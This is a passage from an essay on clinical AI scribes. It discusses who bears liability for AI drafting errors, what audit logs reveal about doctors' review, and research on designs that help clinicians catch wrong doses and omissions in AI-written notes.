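This creates a problem for safety as well as fairness. If vendors and hospitals can rely on the doctor's signature for legal protection, vendors may have less reason to make errors rarer or easier to see, and hospitals may have less reason to give doctors time to check. Yet both can do more than an individual doctor to prevent errors that recur in thousands of notes.

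In October 2026, the American Medical Association set out a framework that would split liability for harm from clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's legal losses. Vendors can use these clauses to pass the cost of a claim to their customers.

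The association went further in November, when it called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability for injuries caused by AI products they used as intended. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require the use of a product that causes harm. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure could help doctors in court as well as in the clinic, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate.

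The association lobbies for physicians, and legal protection for everything they signed would remove one of the few penalties for not reading the drafts. But much would depend on how courts interpreted the words "as intended". If they treated reviewing the draft as part of a scribe's intended use, a doctor who read the note and missed a subtle error would be protected, but one who signed without reading it would not. This seems about right, but courts would need evidence beyond the signature to tell the two doctors apart.

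A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party can check. Doctors would answer for what they saw and heard, and for reading the notes of their own visits. Hospitals would answer for the time they allow and the tools they require doctors to use, and vendors for errors that no reasonable reader would catch. Part of this idea is already familiar to radiologists. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI causes harm, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

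### What audit logs could prove

Electronic record systems can log when a doctor opened a draft, what they changed and when they signed it. A lawyer could learn much more from this log than from the signature.

| What the log shows | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor signed a 168-word draft after four seconds | The doctor did not read all of it | Whether reading it would have revealed the error |
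| The draft was open for three minutes | The doctor had time to read it | Whether the doctor was reading it |
| The doctor corrected a dose in the third line | The doctor read that line | Whether the doctor read the rest |
| The doctor opened the part of the transcript behind the disputed sentence | The doctor looked for evidence | Whether the doctor understood it |
| The same error appears in the draft and the signed note | The error came from the AI and got past the doctor | Whether the doctor noticed it |

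Logs can also help a careful doctor. If they show that the doctor spent two minutes on a draft and corrected four other mistakes, they are much better evidence against an accusation of signing blindly than a signature alone. The experiment on reading scans twice suggests that jurors would give the doctor credit for this care if the doctor could show it.

The last row of the table requires the hospital to keep both the original draft and the signed note, and ideally the recording, which some scribes don't store. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals already keep permanent records of what an AI found on a scan.

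Deleting such material may carry a legal risk. Berz argues that when a party fails to preserve or disclose information within its control, courts can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing information would have counted against that party. A hospital that deletes all recordings after a fixed period for privacy reasons should be in a better position than one that deletes them after a complaint, but it would still have less evidence to defend its doctors.

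Close monitoring could also change how doctors behave without getting them to read the drafts. If they knew that signing after four seconds looked bad, some would leave the draft open while they did something else. Hospitals, which hold the logs, could also use them to blame a doctor for rushing while saying little about how many patients the hospital had booked that afternoon.

But the same logs could show what the hospital knew. Signing every note within seconds is probably a bad habit if only one doctor does it, but if 400 do, the hospital has evidence that its main safeguard isn't working. A patient's lawyer could then ask why the hospital kept relying on the doctors' signatures.

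## Tests of designs that help clinicians check AI drafts

Audit logs reveal a careless review only after the doctor has signed. Several designs are meant to help doctors catch errors before signing, either by making the errors easier to see or by getting doctors to think about the case first. Researchers have tested much of this software, but they have rarely measured whether doctors who use it leave fewer errors in the drafts they sign.

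Suppose a 72-year-old woman sees her doctor about stiff, aching shoulders and hips. The doctor diagnoses polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory condition, and prescribes 15 mg of the steroid prednisone a day. The woman also mentions losing six kilograms in three months without trying, which could be a sign of cancer. The AI draft gives the dose as 50 mg and leaves out the weight loss.

Both errors are realistic. Guo and colleagues found that when clinicians edited what a draft said about medicines, they most often added or corrected a dose or other instructions for taking the drug. Doctors prescribe 50 mg of prednisone for other conditions, so the wrong dose doesn't look absurd. One of the drafts at UC Davis left out a patient's weight loss.

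### Links from the draft to its source

A provenance link connects a sentence in the draft to the passage of transcript or chart it is based on. For example, when the doctor clicks on "prednisone 50 mg daily", the record system opens the transcript at the words "fifteen milligrams". The links are meant to help doctors catch false content without having to search for the evidence.

A link can't expose the missing weight loss because the draft has no sentence about it to click on. The doctor could follow every link, find each statement correct, and never reach the part of the transcript where the woman talks about her weight. A display that highlighted the parts of the transcript the draft doesn't use could reveal the omission, but it would also highlight greetings, small talk and other material that doesn't belong in a note.

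Links can also lead to a source that is wrong, such as a transcript in which the software misheard "fifteen" as "fifty", or a chart containing a diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted such diagnoses into patients' records and had language models summarize the records. Some summaries repeated the inserted diagnosis. A link from such a summary would take the doctor to a real entry in the record, which might make the error more convincing.

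Some vendors already offer links from the draft to its source, such as Abridge's Linked Evidence feature. A vendor's description can show that the links exist, but not whether busy doctors click on them or notice discrepancies when they do.

Most research on links has tested whether they work technically. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) evaluates a system that answers questions about rare diseases and cites published evidence for its claims. The researchers put 15 errors into the evidence. The system repeated two of them, but all 15 remained traceable to a cited source. A careful reader could therefore have found where the errors came from, but this doesn't show that clinicians would have looked. Lyell's students often followed a false alarm even after opening the entry that contradicted it, so some doctors may open the link and still keep the wrong dose.

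### Marks on uncertain passages

Software could also highlight the sentences most likely to be wrong, so that the doctor knows where to look even though AI text sounds equally confident throughout.

*Learning the Phenotype of Medical Hallucinations* describes a system called CHECK that could supply such marks. It estimates the chance of a hallucination partly from how uncertain the model was about each word and how much several models disagreed. Across a range of medical tasks, its area under the curve for detecting hallucinations was 95–98%. The researchers used it to suppress or correct bad answers, which cut one model's hallucination rate on questions about cancer trials from 31% to 0.3%. They don't report a test in which clinicians saw the marks.

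Even a good detector would produce many false marks, because most sentences are correct. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong sentences and mistakenly marks 10% of correct ones. In a 40-sentence note with one error, it would mark about four correct sentences and probably the one with the error. The doctor would have to check only about five sentences instead of 40. But after a few weeks in which four out of five marks were false, the doctor might start ignoring them, as prescribers do with drug alerts.

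The marks could also make doctors less careful with unmarked sentences, just as Lyell's students were less likely to look up a dangerous medicine that the software hadn't flagged.

In the woman's note, a mark might draw attention to the dose if the model was uncertain whether it was 15 or 50. If the transcript already said "fifty", the model would have had no reason to be uncertain. The weight loss could not be marked because the note omits it.

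### A second model that checks the draft

Another approach is to have a second language model compare each statement in the draft with the transcript or the patient's record and show the doctor only the discrepancies.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Stanford that checks AI-written text against the patient's record. On statements from summaries of hospital stays, its best configuration agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time. At that rate, the system would disagree with clinicians on nearly three statements in a 40-statement summary. Most statements in such summaries are probably correct, so the agreement rate doesn't measure what share of the false ones the system caught.

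The source a draft is checked against matters as much as the checker. The woman's doctor chose the prednisone dose during the visit, so her older records can't confirm it. A checker would need the visit transcript, where it should find the mismatch between 15 and 50.

A check that only goes through the statements in a draft would miss anything the draft leaves out, such as a patient's weight loss. Fox and colleagues' AI checkers did little better than chance at noticing missing content, but the team found a way to catch some of it. A model first lists the facts in the transcript, for example "lost six kilograms in three months", and then gives a verdict on whether the note contains each one. This replaces a vague question about what is missing with a simple question about each fact. Most of the improvement came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact and acting on those verdicts, rather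 than from the list alone. The method still fails when a fact is missing from the section where it belongs but appears elsewhere in the note.

How many errors a checker finds depends heavily on its instructions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One model searched the notes for errors, then two others tried to refute each important possible error, with a third breaking ties. This process confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes.

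The researchers then had one model recheck 1,295 candidates from a fifth of the notes under two sets of instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of the candidates with strict instructions and 79.0% with lenient ones, or about one flag per note compared with about nine. Several flags could refer to the same error. A doctor might read a single flag carefully but would probably skim them if each note had nine.

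The strict setting is accurate, but it misses some real errors. A physician co-author reviewed 21 of the confirmed errors and agreed with 20. The physician also reviewed nine important candidate errors that the panel had rejected and judged all nine to be real. The panel had dismissed errors like these because they seemed immaterial or followed a note-writing convention, among other reasons. A hospital that buys a checker therefore has to decide how many missed errors it will accept in exchange for fewer interruptions.

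Vendors' own results are difficult to interpret for the same reason. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the company's notes, while clinicians working without it found them in 6.2%. A buyer can't tell from these percentages whether the software raised many false alarms or the clinicians missed most of the errors. The vendors did not publish full methods for any of the evaluations that Fox and colleagues cite. Fox and colleagues did publish their own method, and they tested no product of their own, but the lead author works at Composo, an AI evaluation company, so they have some stake in the value of automated checks.

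These studies measured how well the checking tools worked but did not test how well doctors performed with them. The exception is Bedi and colleagues, who compared reviews with and without software flags but had too few reviewers to establish how much the flags help.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations, which give reasons for the AI's output, matter more for diagnostic advice than for notes. Suppose the woman's doctor pastes the faulty draft into a chatbot and asks whether the plan makes sense. A good explanation might expose the dosing error by mentioning that 50 mg is unusually high for polymyalgia rheumatica. It might also give convincing reasons why her symptoms fit the diagnosis but omit her weight loss, because the chatbot never received that information.

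A 2023 trial in JAMA, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave early evidence that explanations might not be enough to help clinicians catch AI errors. Jabbour and colleagues had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction.

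Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Biased AI predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a heat map highlights an irrelevant part of the image, the clinician still has to recognize this and reject the prediction.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

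| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis without an explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their results support this only when it is compared with the list of diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with no explanation.

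The 7.2-point advantage of reasoning over a bare diagnosis probably has other causes. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to 5 points. Radiologists were also somewhat more likely to follow its correct diagnoses. In an analysis of only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. But that analysis left out the cases where the format could have mattered most. Another analysis, which adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, still favored reasoning, so the question isn't settled.

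The risk is clearer with the long lists. A doctor who sees five named diagnoses may assume the right one is among them and stop thinking of others.

The comparison of laypeople and physicians mentioned earlier comes from a dermatology study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments. In one, 623 laypeople judged whether moles were cancerous. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only its prediction and by 21.1 points if a language model explained the prediction. When the AI was right, language model explanations produced the largest gain in accuracy.

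In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs. They improved most, by 25.8 points, when they saw a prediction without any explanation. They improved by 17.7 points with a language model's explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but this offers limited reassurance because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could hardly lower it. With AI, they reached about 33%, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases, so they evidently often didn't put its correct diagnoses first either. The explanations did have one benefit, because physicians who saw them were better at telling when they were likely to be right.

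Specialists may gain a little more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI and 82.7% with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. With the explanations, 34 of them did better but 20 did worse. An earlier study of the same approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI, which is useful only if the AI is reliable.

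These results differ partly because the studies used "explanation" to mean different things. In Xu's study, an image classifier made the diagnosis and a language model then wrote reasons for it, so a wrong diagnosis came with plausible reasons. In Spitzer's study, asking GPT-4 to reason changed the diagnosis as well as the explanation. Jabbour's heat maps showed which parts of the image influenced the model's output but gave no argument that a clinician could examine.

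The reader's knowledge probably matters even more. Someone who knows the subject can compare the explanation with the patient and spot errors, while a beginner may only be able to judge how well it reads. This fits the results for laypeople and Xu's study, in which medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did. Explanations seem to make advice more persuasive, which is good when the advice is right. They help expose errors only if the reader can check the reasons and takes the time to do so.

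### Asking for the doctor's assessment first

To reduce anchoring, the record system could hide the AI's output until the doctor has entered an assessment. For a diagnosis, the doctor would type the likely causes before seeing the AI's list. For a note, the doctor might write two lines right after the visit: "Polymyalgia, start prednisone 15. Unexplained weight loss, needs tests." The system would then show those lines next to the draft.

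This is the only design here that could expose both errors without the transcript, but it depends on the doctor's memory. If the doctor had already forgotten the weight loss, it would be missing from the two lines too.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the timing of the AI's suggestion affects diagnostic accuracy. Half of the participants diagnosed each image before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. The others saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. Among physicians, final accuracy was about the same in both groups, differing by 2 points (confidence interval roughly −9 to +5).

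The researchers nevertheless recommend asking for the clinician's judgment before showing the AI's, because seeing the AI's first made people more deferential. Among physicians who saw a language model's explanation, the share they classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's judgment came first. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

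But the measure of deference was crude. Xu and colleagues counted physicians as deferential if they answered incorrectly every time the AI was wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such cases. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, about three quarters of physicians would have got them all wrong even if they had ignored the AI. The difference between the groups may still be real, but it is weak evidence for redesigning every record system.

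Research on older diagnostic software, cited by Spitzer and colleagues, also gives a reason to show the AI's suggestion early. Suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped very little afterwards. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may reject good advice as well as bad. Writing down an assessment first also won't help a doctor who doesn't know about the correct diagnosis. Sánchez writes that gaps in knowledge cause doctors' diagnostic errors about as often as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results.

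As a compromise, users could give their own hypothesis first, and the AI would then point out other conditions to consider. Zewe reports this suggestion from the dermatology study in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. It seems sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Shorter drafts

A shorter draft contains fewer statements to check. At 99% accuracy per statement, cutting a draft from 40 statements to 15 would lower the chance of at least one error from about 33% to 14%.

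*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the Dartmouth analysis of patient messages, gives some idea of how much surplus text AI drafts contain. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations in which clinicians had written the replies themselves. They used nearly all of these to train models, then had several models draft replies to test sets of 100 to 300 messages. Software compared the drafts with the clinicians' replies, sentence by sentence.

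The best commercial model in the comparison was Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions describing what good replies contain. Only 20% of its draft matched what the clinician had written, and the draft covered 43% of the clinician's reply, so the clinician would have to delete four fifths of the draft and write more than half of the reply. The researchers combine the two figures into a single score and estimate that the draft would reduce editing by 26%.

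Much of the excess was medical commentary. Of the drafts from models without special instructions or training, 89% assessed the patient's condition and 82% proposed a plan, compared with 34% and 19% of the clinicians' replies.

However, the estimate probably exaggerates how much clinicians would change. It counts every difference from one clinician's reply as an edit, but a clinician may keep a good sentence that they wouldn't have written. When the researchers used another clinician's reply as the draft, the estimated reduction was only 24%, about the same as for the best AI drafts.

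The study did not measure time either. Dartmouth's news article says the portal uses AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the hospital had not put the models into live use. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says in the article that doctors he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks editing 75% of a draft could take longer than writing the reply, and guesses that drafts will help substantially only if they need less than 30% editing.

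Shortening a draft can remove things that matter, such as information the patient needs, and adding them back takes time. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They thought drafts from two models run by the hospital would need less editing than drafts from Epic's built-in tool, and the biggest differences in quality were in completeness and empathy. However, the hospital was evaluating its own models, and the clinicians estimated the editing effort instead of doing the editing.

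In the woman's note, a wrong dose would be easier to spot in five lines than in 40. But software that shortens the note is also more likely to drop a passing remark about weight. Cutting text the doctor doesn't need, such as a diagnosis repeated in three places, would be better.

### Monitoring who checks

Monitoring is meant to identify doctors who have stopped reading AI drafts. It would not correct the woman's note before her doctor signed it, but it might reveal a habit that leaves such errors uncorrected.

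The simplest version flags users who never edit the drafts. How suspicious that is depends on the quality of the drafts. Physicians at UC Davis found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. At that rate, the chance of 20 faultless drafts in a row is about 1 in 2,000, so a doctor who signed 20 unchanged would almost certainly have missed something. If a doctor has simple cases and 95% of the drafts are faultless, the chance is 36%, and a flag would be unfair. Doctors could also avoid the flag by changing one word in each note.

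A stronger version occasionally plants a test error. Airports test security staff this way by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A record system could change the dose in one draft out of 100 and check whether the doctor corrects it. If the doctor tried to sign the note with the error still in it, the system would block the signature, reveal the planted error and restore the original text.

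A doctor who signs 5,500 notes a year would encounter about 55 test errors. If the doctor caught 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 47% to 73%. That is precise enough to identify someone who hardly reads the drafts, but not to rank similar colleagues.

Planting errors in real patients' notes is risky, however. If the system failed, a false dose could stay in the record, and doctors might reasonably resent extra mistakes on a busy day. Planted errors would also mostly measure how well doctors catch false content. Removing the woman's weight loss would be a useful test of whether they notice omissions, but Fox and colleagues found it difficult to remove facts cleanly from notes even in the laboratory. A hospital could reduce the danger by using invented patients, but doctors could then recognize the tests more easily.

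No trial appears to have shown that either kind of monitoring makes doctors catch more real errors in AI drafts.

### Checking uses up the time that drafts save

Each of these designs gives the doctor an extra task, such as following a link, dismissing a false flag or writing down an assessment, which takes up some of the time the draft was meant to save. Earlier estimates can give a rough idea of the benefit gained for that time. If doctors would otherwise sign 18 notes with a serious error in every 1,000, an extra check that catches half of those errors would reduce the number to nine.

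| Extra time per note | Extra time per 1,000 notes | Time per serious error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.4 hours | 9 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 37 minutes |
| 90 seconds | 25 hours | 2.8 hours |

Spending 37 minutes to prevent a serious error seems well worth it. But if the scribe saves one minute per note, a 20-second check uses up a third of that time, and a 90-second check makes writing notes slower than it would be without the scribe. Doctors spend this time at every visit, while most of the errors prevented would have harmed someone else or nobody, so doctors will be tempted to click through any check they can.

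Better models make the 20-second check harder to justify. If serious errors became ten times rarer, doctors would spend about six hours on checks for every one they caught. A hospital might then reasonably drop the check, even though the remaining errors could be just as dangerous and doctors would be less prepared for them.

The most promising way to reduce the effort of checking is to concentrate checks where serious errors are common. In Fox and colleagues' comparison of three scribes, the failures clustered in medicines, allergies, invented patient identities and physical examinations that never happened. Software can prevent some of these without any effort from the doctor, by filling in the patient's identity from the record and leaving the examination section out of notes on telephone calls.

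For medicines, the system could prompt the doctor to confirm only new or changed doses, preferably by typing the number instead of clicking "yes". The woman's doctor would type 15, and the system would detect that this doesn't match the 50 in the draft. This would take a few seconds, and only in visits where a prescription changes.

The missing weight loss is harder to catch quickly because nobody knows in advance which fact will be left out. Software could find it by comparing the draft with the transcript fact by fact, but it would have to rank six lost kilograms above a remark about the weather. If it showed the doctor only the one or two most important missing facts, checking them could take less time than rereading the whole draft, and it would catch omissions that rereading can't reveal. A trial could test this by removing important facts from drafts and randomly assigning doctors to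 see the list or not. It should measure both the errors left in the signed notes and the minutes doctors spent on each note, since a design that improves only one of these may not be worth using.
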